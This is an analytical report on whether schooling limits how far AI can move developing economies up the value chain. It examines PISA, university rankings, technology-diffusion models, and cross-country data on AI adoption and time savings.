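# Whether Educational Attainment Limits How Far AI Can Move Developing Economies up the Value Chain

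## The claim, and how schooling could limit what a country gains from AI

More than four in five people live in developing economies, those the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. Artificial intelligence (AI) reached these countries quickly. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that year's World Development Report, puts poorer countries' lag behind richer ones at about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries supplied half its traffic. With access spreading this fast, much of the debate is now about what poorer countries will be able to do with AI.

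One view is that a poorer country can gain from AI only as far as its people's skills allow, and that anyone can judge those skills from two public sources: the country's scores on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and its universities' positions in world rankings. People who hold this view often also claim that buyers in poorer markets will choose cheap AI models over premium ones. Part of this is probably right, but the argument combines several claims, and people often cite evidence for one as if it settled another.

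### Three links

The argument has three steps, each of which could be true even if the next is false. Skills determine who uses AI. Using AI makes people and firms more productive, and more so where skills are good. Higher productivity then moves the country into better-paid kinds of work.

One step in the claim is that a lack of skills limits AI use. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost no chatbot users lack schooling altogether, while 59% of people in low-income countries do. This is weaker support than it appears, because it compares users worldwide with the populations of the poorest countries, where people without schooling also tend to lack electricity, a phone and money. National wealth also accounts for about half of the variation in countries' results on PISA, a test run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,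 according to the OECD's *Executive Summary* of the 2025 round. So a raw correlation between test scores and AI use is partly a correlation between income and AI use. Better evidence would compare people, or countries, with similar incomes, connections and languages but different schooling. The link would be supported if a gap in AI use remained, and weakened if the gap vanished or if people who cannot read took up AI by voice.

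The link between AI use and productivity needs a different kind of evidence. *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) argues that productivity gains are an expected result of a technology's spread and should not be used to measure it. Chaar and colleagues split a country's gain into three factors: adoption (the share of people or firms that use AI), exposure (the share of the economy's tasks that AI could perform or assist), and the average gain on a task when someone uses AI for it. As a first approximation, the three multiply. In a hypothetical case where AI saves 30% on any task it is used for, an economy with 40% exposure and 60% adoption gains 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 7%. An economy with 20% exposure and 20% adoption gains about 1%, although the tool works equally well in both.

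Chaar and colleagues found no clear sign that task-level gains differ between rich and poor countries. They attribute poor countries' shortfall to lower adoption, where schooling is one obstacle among several, and to lower exposure, which depends on what the economy does. A country of farmers and market traders has fewer tasks for a language model to help with than a country of accountants. Education can change that mix, but it takes decades. The version of the schooling argument tested here is more specific, that well-schooled users get more out of the same tool. Trials showing this would support the argument, while evidence that weaker workers gain more, a pattern called skill-levelling that researchers have found in some workplaces, counts against it.

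The link from productivity to better work has the least evidence. Suppose a clerk processes twice as many forms a day with AI. Her employer might pass the saving on to a foreign client as a lower price. The client might notice that the software now does most of the job and take the work back. Or the employer might use the freed time to bid for more demanding work. Only the last outcome moves the country up the value chain. Chaar and colleagues suggest that AI could help poorer countries climb by easing the flow of knowledge across borders, but they present this as an opportunity and report no measured effect. The link would have support if exporters that adopt AI went on to win more demanding contracts, and earn more per worker, than similar exporters that do not. Firms that become more productive but do the same job for less money would be evidence against it.

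The claim could mean only that schooling helps a country gain from AI, which is hard to dispute and rules out very little. A stronger version is that a country can gain only as far as its people's skills allow. A few countries that gained a great deal despite weak schooling would be enough to refute that version.

### Value chains, and where a country stands in them

A value chain is the series of steps that takes a good or service from design through production to sale. Firms in different countries often carry out different steps, and some steps earn far more per worker than others. A country moves up the value chain, or upgrades, when it shifts into the steps that earn more.

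The smartphone is the standard example among goods. *Capturing Value in Global Networks* (Kenneth Kraemer, Greg Linden and Jason Dedrick, 2011) broke down the retail price of a 2010 iPhone. Apple, which designed and sold the phone, kept about 58% as profit, while the wages of assembly workers in China came to under 2%. *How the iPhone Widens the United States Trade Deficit with the People's Republic of China* (Yuqing Xing and Neal Detert, 2010) had found a similarly small share for an earlier model, with Chinese assembly adding $6.50 to a factory cost of about $179. When Xing repeated the exercise in 2019 for the iPhone X, Chinese firms accounted for about $104 out of $409, roughly a quarter, because by then they also made many of the parts. Chinese firms had upgraded even though the phones were labelled "assembled in China" throughout.

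Services have value chains too. In insurance, designing and pricing a policy takes actuaries, and other workers sell it. When a customer makes a claim, one worker enters the form into a computer, another checks it against the policy, and a third investigates unusual claims. An insurer in London or New York can send the data entry abroad, and often the checking, while keeping design and pricing at home. A country whose firms start with data entry and later run fraud analysis has moved up the chain. It has also moved towards work that generative AI, which produces text and other content, can partly do. Countries that moved up earlier did not have to consider this.

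Economists measure a country's position in two main ways. One is domestic value added in exports, the share of the exports' value that people and firms at home create, as opposed to foreign suppliers. If a factory exports a $400 phone that contains $300 of imported parts, domestic value added is $100, or 25%. If a local firm then uses only local inputs to make a $60 camera module that the factory used to import, the share rises to 40%. The OECD publishes such figures for whole economies. Andersson Lipcsey uses two of them: backward participation, the foreign share of a country's exports (100% minus the domestic share), and forward participation, the country's own value added inside other countries' exports.

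The domestic share is misleading on its own. It is close to 100% for a country that exports crude oil or copper ore, even if that country has upgraded nothing, and it falls when a country moves from exporting rice to assembling electronics, even though wages rise. Upgrading is defined by value added per worker, so the share has to be read alongside employment figures. The statistics are also published late. The 2023 edition that Andersson Lipcsey used ended in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, which is one reason there is so little direct evidence on the last link of the chain.

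The other measure is economic complexity, which César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann introduced in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009). It uses data on which countries export which products in more than their usual proportion. A country's diversity is the number of products it exports well, and a product's ubiquity is the number of countries that export it well. The two counts are then repeatedly adjusted against each other until the ranking settles. A country scores higher if few others can make what it makes, and a product scores higher if the countries that make it are diverse. Looking at hard-to-make products is meant to reveal know-how that no survey would catch. The weakness here is that the measure credits a country for the products it exports, regardless of which production steps it performs. A country that assembles phones gets the same credit for exporting them as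 one that designs their chips. The original index also leaves out services, the focus of much of the current worry about AI.

The value chain in this report is different from the AI supply chain, which is the series of steps that produce AI itself. The World Bank describes the supply chain's layers as hardware, infrastructure such as data centres, data, models and applications, with mined minerals underneath. A handful of firms, mostly American and Chinese, dominate the costly layers. The five largest American cloud companies were on course to spend about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. A country can export minerals for AI and remain poor, while a country that owns no part of the supply chain can still use AI to move from keying in insurance claims to investigating them.

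### What PISA and university rankings measure

PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD originally set each scale so that the average across its members was 500 points and about two-thirds of students scored between 400 and 600. By the 2025 round, the averages had fallen to 482 in science, 463 in mathematics and 461 in reading, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. The OECD estimates that students of this age gain about 20 points in a year of school, but warns against applying that figure mechanically to gaps between countries. Indonesia averaged 389 in science and Singapore 560, a gap of 171 points, which is large even if it can't be converted exactly into years of schooling.

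The scale is also divided into levels. In science, Level 2 begins at 410 points, and the OECD treats it as the baseline for taking part in society. A student below Level 2 may recognise a familiar scientific idea when given few options. A student at Level 2 can give a simple explanation of an everyday event, find the evidence in a graph that supports a claim, and judge whether a source is credible by one basic criterion, such as its author's expertise. These skills seem similar to those needed to check a chatbot's answer, though nobody designed the threshold for that purpose. Across OECD countries, 74% of students reach Level 2, but in 11 of the participating school systems more than three-quarters do not. About 7% of students in OECD countries are top performers, at Levels 5 and 6, which begin at 633 points.

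PISA tests 15-year-olds who are enrolled in Grade 7 or higher, according to the OECD's *The PISA target population and the PISA samples*. This excludes teenagers who have left school or have repeated so many years that they are still in primary classes, and it excludes more people in poor countries. Wider access to school can therefore look like a decline in learning. In Costa Rica, reading and mathematics scores appeared to fall as secondary school enrolment grew. The OECD's *Fifteen-year-old students in Costa Rica and the context in which they learn* links the fall to more teenagers from marginalised families entering school, and suggests that the results of better-off students had not worsened. The table does not include India, and some of its entries cover only part of a country. China's figure, the highest in the world in science and mathematics, comes from Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu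 and Zhejiang, and Tajikistan's comes from its capital.

The timing of PISA is also a problem, because it describes people who will enter the workforce over the next decade. A 45-year-old manager deciding today whether her firm should buy an AI tool turned 15 before the first PISA round in 2000.

University rankings are an even less direct measure of a workforce's skills. The Shanghai ranking gives 30% of its weight to Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals won by a university's staff and former students, and most of the rest to published papers and highly cited researchers. The ranking by QS, a British education company, gives 45% to surveys of reputation among academics and employers. Times Higher Education gives almost 60% to research quality and research environment. None of these rankings measures what graduates can do, how many graduates a country produces, or whether they stay. At best, the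 rankings indicate whether a country has somewhere to train researchers.

So "education" in the argument covers at least three quantities that can come apart:

- **Years of schooling**, or educational attainment in the strict sense. This is what censuses record and what most economic models use.
- **Average learning**, which PISA comes closest to measuring. In sub-Saharan Africa, the World Bank reports, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, and many of them are in school. To combine years with learning, World Bank researchers multiply a country's expected years of schooling by its average test score as a fraction of 625, a mark they treat as advanced. Ten years at an average of 400 then count as 6.4.
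- **The size of the top group**, which averages hide. Bulgaria and Malaysia have almost the same PISA means in all three subjects, and about 42% of students in each fall below Level 2 in every subject. Yet by the OECD's figures 4.1% of Bulgarian students are top performers in at least one subject, against 0.8% of Malaysian students. Population matters here as well, since 1% of a yearly cohort of 20 million is 200,000 people, more than many rich countries have in the whole age group.

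Even the choice of test can change how far behind a country appears. PISA 2025 added an assessment of computational problem solving, in which students build and debug things with digital tools. Malaysia scored 63 points below the OECD average in science but only 16 points below it in computational problem solving.

### How schooling could set the pace of catching up

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps set out the classic model behind the schooling argument in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They started from the example of farming. Better-educated farmers took up new seeds and methods sooner because they could follow the information and judge which ones were worth the risk. Nelson and Phelps concluded that education matters most where technology is changing, and much less where people repeat a routine.

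Let T be the frontier, the best technology available in the world, and A the level a country has put into practice. Let h stand for its human capital, the skills and knowledge that make its people productive. Then A grows at the rate

φ(h) × (T − A)/A

where φ is a number that rises with h. Multiply through by A and the meaning is plainer: each year the country closes a fraction φ of the gap between itself and the frontier. With φ = 0.02 it closes 2% of the gap.

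The frontier moves as well, at some rate g. The country's relative position A/T stops changing when A also grows at g, so

φ × (T − A)/A = g

which rearranges to T/A = 1 + g/φ, and therefore

A/T = φ/(φ + g).

A country that starts above or below this position moves to it. Schooling determines how far behind the country ends up, but not its long-run growth rate, which is g for every country.

Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel proposed a more pessimistic version in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2005). In their logistic form, A grows at φ(h) × (1 − A/T), so growth can never exceed φ, however large the gap. In the original model, a country very far behind grows very fast because (T − A)/A becomes huge. The rationale for the logistic form is that a country far from the frontier has trouble using frontier methods at all. Setting growth equal to g again gives A/T = 1 − g/φ. If φ is below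 g, no such position exists, and the country falls ever further behind.

The table applies both formulas to a country with weak schooling (φ = 0.02) and one with better schooling (φ = 0.06). For each country, it compares frontier growth of 2% a year with growth of 4%, which might happen if AI sped up discovery.

| Schooling effect φ | Frontier growth g | A/T, Nelson–Phelps | A/T, logistic form |
|---|---|---|---|
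| 0.02 | 2% | 0.50 | 0 (slips behind slowly) |
| 0.06 | 2% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 4% | 0.33 | none (falls behind for good) |
| 0.06 | 4% | 0.60 | 0.33 |

In the Nelson–Phelps columns, a faster frontier lowers both countries' positions relative to the leader, and the less-schooled country loses more ground. The better-schooled country goes from 1.5 to 1.8 times as advanced as the other. Both end up growing at 4% a year instead of 2%, so even the less-schooled country is better off in absolute terms. That gain disappears in the logistic form, where a country with φ = 0.02 can never grow faster than 2% a year. Against a 4% frontier, its relative position eventually halves about every 35 years.

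It therefore matters which form is right. Benhabib and Spiegel tested both on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the data favoured the logistic form. They identified 27 countries with too little schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the leader, and in 22 of them productivity did grow more slowly than the leader's over the next 35 years. That is a respectable record for a model with one main variable. However, countries where adults had little schooling in 1960 also tended to have new and fragile states, poor health and few roads, which may explain some of the apparent effect of schooling. The test also used years of schooling, so it cannot show whether what matters is how much people learned or the size of the top group.

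In both formulas, a country's relative position, A/T, depends only on the ratio of φ to g. If AI doubles both the speed of the frontier and the speed at which a poorly schooled country absorbs new methods, that country's relative position does not change. Nelson and Phelps had no reason to consider a technology that speeds up absorption itself, since a chatbot can explain new methods to its users and earlier tools such as the seed drill could not. If AI raised φ from 0.02 to 0.06 while the frontier sped up from 2% to 4%, the poorly schooled country would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 of the frontier level in one model, and in the other it would go from falling behind to holding a third of the frontier level.

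### The case that AI supplies the missing expertise

The opposing view rests on that possibility. The first chapter of the World Bank's report argues that earlier technologies took over routine work, while AI can take on tasks that call for judgement, such as diagnosing a crop disease from a blurry photograph or deciding whether a child's symptoms need urgent referral. Poor countries lack these skills, which take a long time to develop. Training a doctor, for example, takes almost a decade. If software can do part of the doctor's work now, a shortage of schooling becomes a reason to expect larger gains, because a technology helps most where the skills it supplies are scarcest.

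The chapter describes several routes. AI may take over the most expert tasks within an occupation, so that people with less training can enter it. The Bank's example is a junior insurance officer who could run a branch once software handles risk and compliance. A task may also move to a neighbouring occupation, as when a junior farm adviser uses an AI tool to interpret soil readings that used to need an agronomist. Or AI may make people faster at work they already do, such as teachers' marking.

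In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), the MIT labour economist David Autor makes the related argument that AI could let workers without elite training make some of the decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers. But he says these workers need relevant training for the tool to build on, a condition that advocates of the optimistic view sometimes omit. A nail gun, for example, helps a roofer work faster, but a careless amateur can hurt someone with it. Applied to schooling, this suggests that AI lowers the requirement for a task without removing it, and that the tool may do harm when its user is below some level of skill.

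How far AI lowers entry requirements is an open empirical question. The World Bank's list of occupations with falling entry requirements, which includes pharmacists and town planners, is based on an estimate of which tasks AI could take over, not on records of people being hired with less training. According to the same chapter, jobs with the same title also involve different work in different places. Information technology professionals in poorer countries, for example, do fewer analytical tasks and more routine manual ones than those in rich countries, so there may be less expert work there for AI to assist than the job titles imply.

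The argument from scarcity also depends on which input is scarcest. AI relieves the tightest constraint if that is skilled labour, but if electricity is scarcer still, expert advice on a phone is no help to people who cannot charge it. The same technology can also benefit one country and harm another. The chapter opens with Kenyan maize farmers who gained a source of advice they had lacked, and with customer service workers in India who lost tasks they were paid to do.

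AI could also lower the pay for the skilled work it opens to poorer countries. *Expertise* (2025), by Autor and Neil Thompson, argues that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. When it removes the easy tasks in a job, the job becomes more specialised, pays more and employs fewer people. When it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment grows and wages fall. The hope that AI will move poor countries up the value chain relies on the second case. But higher-value work pays well partly because few people can do it. If AI lets workers in thirty countries investigate insurance fraud, that work may no longer pay much better than data entry did. Cheaper expertise would still greatly benefit farmers and patients who use it at home, but it is much less clear whether it would help a country sell expertise abroad.

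The stock of skills can also change as AI spreads. The World Bank reports early signs that students are letting AI do some of their thinking, and that fewer entry-level jobs in fields such as software services mean fewer chances to learn at work. In the model, AI might raise φ for a given h while slowly lowering h.

### Adopt, adapt, advance

"Skills" is too broad a term to settle any of this, but the World Bank's scheme for how countries benefit from AI helps to break it down. Countries can adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local needs, or advance the technology by building frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. The Bank advises most developing countries to start with adopting, put most effort into adapting, and leave advancing for later, if at all.

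Adopting AI requires electricity, an internet or phone connection, and basic education. Most people need to be able to read and to have enough judgement to doubt a bad answer, so the share who reach something like PISA's Level 2 matters more than the country's average score, and its universities hardly matter. Chaar and colleagues put literacy at 63% in low-income countries and 78% in lower-middle-income ones, so many adults there cannot use typed chatbots. Voice services on ordinary phones could reduce the need for literacy, though they suit simple advice better than office work.

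Adaptation requires different skills. Imported tools can fail when local conditions differ from those in their training data. An eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took, because the light in their clinics differed from the light in its training pictures. In Nigeria, an AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Correcting such faults takes people who can program and people who know how a Nigerian clinic works, ideally working together. Instead of building a model from scratch, they can start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify. AI coding assistants also now let people with little programming experience build simple applications. Adaptation seems to need a fairly large middle layer of technicians, developers and experienced practitioners. PISA tests people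 too young to belong to this group, and university rankings mostly concern people with more advanced training. The two measures on which the schooling argument relies are therefore weakest for adaptation, the step where the World Bank expects the largest benefits.

Advancing the frontier takes world-class researchers, chips, data centres and a great deal of money. The number of top researchers matters far more here than the average level of education, so a country with poor schools for most children could in principle have enough brilliant graduates to compete. University rankings are more useful at this step than at others, but they reflect where researchers trained, which may not be where they work. The World Bank finds that the United States continues to attract the most top AI talent, wherever it was educated.

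## AI use across countries: what income and education each explain

Economists have more data on whether skills decide who uses AI than on any other part of the schooling argument. No census counts AI users, so technology companies estimate national figures from their own records, and economists compare those estimates with each country's income, jobs and education. In every dataset, people in richer countries use AI much more. It is harder to tell whether their schools are the reason, because most countries with good schools also have more money, computers and office jobs.

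### How companies count users

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines adoption as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates this share from anonymised activity records in its own software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, used AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest release, gives second-quarter figures of 28.8% for the North, 16.2% for the South and 18.8% worldwide.

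Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts AI adoption in late 2025 at 24.7% in the North and 14.1% in the South, and describes the divide as widening. The gap did grow in percentage points, from 10.6 to 12.6 by mid-2026, but the ratio of the northern rate to the southern one barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.78. If weak skills were already capping adoption in the South, adoption there should be growing much more slowly than in the North in proportional terms, and so far it is not. However, three readings in under a year are too few to rule out such a cap.

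Most people in poor countries go online by phone, but Microsoft's software runs mainly on computers, so the company has to infer what phone users do. The few people who own a computer tend to be richer and better educated than their neighbours, so Microsoft's estimate of AI use there may be too high.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index of Claude usage by country. It divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Singapore scored 4.6 and India 0.27, which means the average working-age Singaporean used Claude about 17 times as much as the average working-age Indian. The index counts conversations, so a programmer who starts fifty a week counts as much as fifty people who start one each. Claude is also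 unusually popular with programmers, and Anthropic does not offer it in China.

Researchers have used traffic to ChatGPT's website as a third measure. It covers the most popular chatbot, but it assigns people who use a virtual private network to the wrong country. It also misses people who use the phone app, so it probably understates use in places where people own phones but no other computers.

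The World Bank reports that an internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country. Microsoft's ratio between the Global North and South is much smaller, but the two figures are compatible because they compare different groups of countries. The Global South includes Brazil, India and other middle-income countries with hundreds of millions of users between them. The Bank's low-income group contains only about two dozen of the poorest countries, most of them in Africa, so a North–South average hides how much lower use is there. The Bank's figure covers only internet users, so a lack of internet access cannot explain the gap, although slow, expensive or unreliable connections might.

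### The Emirates, Japan and other exceptions

Among rich countries, AI adoption bears little relation to test scores. The United Arab Emirates leads the world at 73.3%, according to البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report on Microsoft's second-quarter data. IT之家 puts Singapore at 64.3%, the United States at 33.0% and Japan at 24.7%, about a third of the Emirati rate. Yet in the 2022 round of PISA, Japanese 15-year-olds averaged 536 points in mathematics, while Emirati students averaged 431, below the OECD average of 472. These figures don't establish a negative relationship, since Singapore had the highest score in that round and is also near the top for AI use.

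The high Emirati figure has several plausible explanations, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. PISA is a poor guide to the schooling of working-age residents, because most are foreigners who went to school elsewhere. Many of them came for office jobs. Almost everyone is online, and the government has promoted AI since it appointed a minister for the subject in 2017. Some of the lead may also come from the scaling. The country employs large numbers of building labourers, drivers and domestic workers, so it would be surprising if nearly three in four of all working-age people there used generative AI.

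The Emirates show that a country can obtain skilled AI users by recruiting them from abroad instead of educating them. They are therefore poor evidence that schooling doesn't matter. Few developing economies can afford to recruit this way, and many lose graduates to richer countries.

Japan's low rate of AI use may have more to do with language and habit than with ability. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* attributes part of the recent growth in Asia, including Japan, to models' improving command of Asian languages. Japanese adults' use of AI rose by about a tenth in one quarter in spring 2026, too short a time for their education levels to have changed much.

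### How much the mix of jobs explains

Poor countries' shortage of office jobs could explain much of the gap in use, however well people read or reason, but a World Bank comparison suggests it can't explain all of it. AI exposure is only about three times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. If people used ChatGPT strictly in proportion to the tasks it could help with, the 36-fold gap would shrink to 3-fold, leaving a factor of 12 for other causes to explain. This estimate is rough because people also use chatbots for homework and leisure.

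*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calculates AI exposure for 141 countries. Each occupation has a score that estimates how far current AI could speed up its tasks, and a country's score is the average across its workers. Luxembourg scores highest, at 0.37, and Burundi lowest, at 0.14. The United States scores 0.323, the Philippines 0.252, Vietnam 0.225 and India 0.217. These scores reflect very different mixes of jobs. White-collar workers, defined in the study as managers, professionals, technicians and clerks, make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

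The method gives an accountant in Lagos the same exposure score as one in London. If accountants in poorer countries do more routine work on paper, as the World Bank's evidence on job titles implies, true exposure there is lower and the gap is wider than estimated.

Murugan and colleagues then tested how well exposure predicts actual use, using Anthropic's data on Claude use per head, OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT messages per head, and Microsoft's adoption rates. For each measure, they estimated how much of the variation between countries is explained by national income, the white-collar share of jobs, and exposure, separately and in combination.

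| Measure of AI use | Countries | Income alone | White-collar share alone | Exposure alone | Income and white-collar share | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use per head | 114 | 84% | 79% | 77% | 86% | 86% |
| ChatGPT ranking | 88 | 87% | 83% | 81% | 91% | 91% |
| Microsoft adoption rate | 106 | 60% | 65% | 61% | 67% | 67% |

Each of the three measures predicts AI use well on its own. Exposure adds essentially nothing to the other two because it largely repeats the white-collar share. Murugan and colleagues built the exposure score from the mix of occupations, and the white-collar share alone accounts for 91% of its variation. The jobs people do still strongly predict AI use, even among countries with similar incomes.

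The United Arab Emirates is an outlier in the same results. In the fitted relationship, a 0.10 rise in exposure is associated with adoption about 20 percentage points higher. The Emirates' exposure is 0.281, close to Brazil's, which implies an adoption rate 8 or 9 points below the American one. In the first quarter of 2026, the period these regressions cover, the Emirates' rate was 39 points above it.

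None of these regressions includes a measure of schooling. Income and white-collar share leave 14% of the variation in Claude use unexplained, 9% for ChatGPT and 33% for Microsoft's measure. Adding schooling to the regressions could at most explain this remainder, some of which must be measurement error, so it couldn't improve predictions of Claude or ChatGPT use by much.

That limit applies to forecasting and doesn't show how much education causes. A country has accountants, engineers and clerks partly because it taught people to read and calculate, and decades of good schooling may also have made it richer. Holding income and white-collar jobs constant therefore removes the two main ways schooling could have led to AI use. The table is consistent with education mattering a great deal over fifty years or hardly at all.

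### Degrees within countries and between them

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses a 2024 survey in which interviewers asked roughly 36,600 workers in 35 European countries whether they used AI tools such as ChatGPT in their jobs. About 12% did, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Use rose steeply with exposure to AI, from 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth.

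Henseke compared graduates with non-graduates in the same broad occupation. On average, a one standard deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with about 10 more AI users per hundred workers. The increase was 3.8 users per hundred larger for graduates than for comparable colleagues without a degree. Controlling for training, job content and employees' say in decisions reduced this difference to 2.7, which was still statistically significant. Earlier studies that Henseke reviews had similar findings. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that graduates were much more likely to use ChatGPT than other workers in the same exposed occupations, and that non-users most often said they needed training. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found that education and job complexity were the best individual predictors of AI use.

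Within a country, people with more education use AI more, even when their jobs are similar. But this doesn't show that having more graduates makes a country use AI more. Henseke calculated how steeply AI use rises with exposure in each country and examined which national characteristics go with a steeper rise. The best predictor by far was the share of workers who spend almost all their time at a computer, with a correlation of 0.88. After controlling for computer use, the correlation was 0.49 for workplace training, 0.41 for the share of demanding mental work in the country's jobs, 0.04 for output per worker, and −0.13 for the share of workers with tertiary education.

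That last number measures the link between the share of graduates and the steepness of the rise among countries with similar levels of computer use, not the correlation between graduates and AI adoption. With 35 countries, it is also indistinguishable from zero. Henseke reads it as a sign that educated workforces adopt AI because they use computers, and not because of education as such. That is possible, but people may also get computer-based jobs because of their education, in which case controlling for computer use also removes most of education's effect.

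The European setting also limits the conclusion. Nearly every adult in these countries can read, and children attend school into their teens. When basic education varies this little, it can look less important than it is. Comparing Romania with Denmark may therefore reveal little about countries where a third of adults are illiterate.

A large gap in AI use between graduates and other adults can produce a much smaller gap between countries. Suppose that in every country 40% of graduates and 20% of other adults use AI. A country where 10% of adults are graduates would have an adoption rate of 22%, and one where 40% are graduates would have a rate of 28%. Quadrupling the share of graduates would add only 6 points, about half the current gap between the Global North and South, even though graduates are twice as likely to use AI. For education to explain more than this, it would have to affect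 people other than graduates. Colleagues might show each other what the tools can do, or educated managers might buy them for the whole office. Whether adults can read a paragraph could also matter more than whether they have a university degree.

Management seems to affect how much workers use AI. In a 2026 comparison of the United States and Europe, Bick and colleagues found that the make-up of the workforce and of firms explained about 55% of the difference in workers' use of AI. That make-up includes age, occupation, industry and employer size as well as education, so education's own share is far below 55%. According to Henseke, they also found that American employers encourage AI use more, by supplying tools and training, and that better-managed firms do most of this. The countries in the study are all rich and well schooled. If management helps explain differences in AI use even among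 them, a poor country's low rate of use is not by itself evidence about its schools.

### Who saves time, and how much

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated the value of the time people save with AI, which usage rates don't measure. They used samples of about a million Claude conversations from each of five periods between January 2025 and February 2026, which Anthropic had matched to occupational tasks. Each task has an estimate of how long a person would need with and without AI. The estimate for changing existing software, for example, is 3.5 hours without AI and about 18 minutes with it. Fan and Nguyen scaled the savings up to all AI platforms and valued each hour saved at the local wage for the occupation.

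The paper values the hours saved with AI in early 2026 at $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries, or 3.4% of their combined GDP. The savings equal 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, roughly 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. The share is smaller in poor countries because they have far fewer AI conversations per worker. Low wages alone do not explain the gap, since the paper values the hours at local wages and divides by local GDP.

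The estimated levels are less reliable than the ranking. Claude produced the time estimates, and the number of conversations worldwide is an informed guess. Other reasonable guesses give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. Fan and Nguyen also say they measure the value of the time saved, not GDP growth, since an hour saved is not the same as an hour of extra output.

Their second measure, the AI concentration index, shows whether the savings go to well-paid or badly paid occupations. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for savings spread in line with employment and positive values when they go mostly to the better paid. Imagine a country with four equally large groups of workers who are, in order of pay, farmhands, shop assistants, clerks and professionals. Each group's rank is the midpoint of its stretch of the pay ladder: 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Suppose they receive 5%, 5%, 10%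 and 80% of the hours that AI saves. For groups of equal size, the index is twice the sum of each share multiplied by the distance of its rank from the middle:

2 × [0.05 × (−0.375) + 0.05 × (−0.125) + 0.10 × 0.125 + 0.80 × 0.375] ≈ 0.58

If each group received 25%, the terms would cancel and the index would be 0. The United States scores 0.49, India 0.84 and Tanzania 0.98. (When groups differ in size, the paper's formula gives large ones more weight than the textbook version does. On the same American data the textbook version would give about 0.44.)

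Much of the difference in scores is built into the measure, which can be higher simply because fewer workers are professionals. Tanzania's score of 0.98 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its professionals are the only ones who benefit from AI. If professionals in the imaginary country receive all the savings, the index is 2 × (0.875 − 0.5), or 0.75. If they are only the best-paid 5% of workers and still receive all the savings, their rank becomes 0.975 and the index rises to 0.95. Fewer than 5% of Tanzanian workers are professionals, compared with 23% of American workers.

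Schooling probably matters here, although the paper doesn't test it, because a country that educates few professionals has few people in the jobs where AI now saves the most time. In the United States, too, professionals receive 84% of the hours saved. The country differs mainly in having so many professionals, though its clerks and sales staff also make some use of AI.

Two features of the data exaggerate the contrast. First, to protect privacy, Anthropic withholds any task that too few people in a country asked about. Where use is low, only the most common tasks remain, and in 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen could follow over time, all the remaining conversations fell into a single occupational group. Second, helping students with coursework counts as work by education professionals, so a Ugandan student who asks Claude about an essay may appear in the data as a teacher who saved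 two and a half hours.

The concentration is declining in many countries. Between August and November 2025 the index fell in 23 of the 81 countries, and over the next three months it fell in 43. It switched from rising to falling in 26 countries, 12 of them middle-income.

Income predicts how concentrated AI use is, but having English as an official language, not income, predicts whether that concentration is falling. Fan and Nguyen argue that this is because English-speaking countries write their laws, textbooks and business documents in English, and models learn local facts from such documents during training. A clerk in Nairobi can then get a usable answer about a Kenyan form, while a clerk in Dakar may not get one about a Senegalese form. They do not think fluency is the reason, since current models converse in dozens of languages.

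The mechanism is plausible but untested, and the effect is small. English is associated with an extra fall of about 0.004 every three months. At that rate, closing a gap as wide as that between India and the United States would take more than 20 years. Countries with official English also differ in other ways, such as teaching in English and working for foreign clients. According to the literature review in Henseke's study, Liu and Wang (2026) find that actual fluency in English is associated with heavier use of generative AI, as are human capital, digital infrastructure, a young population and a large service sector. If fluency matters, part of the language effect is an education effect, because most people outside the English-speaking world learn English at school.

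### Why readiness scores cannot isolate education

These regressions do not include education. Fan and Nguyen used only the regulation score from the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which also rates countries on digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policy, and innovation. They left out the other three scores because these were too closely correlated with income to include separately. The human-capital score, which could have stood in for education, has a correlation of 0.87 with income per head.

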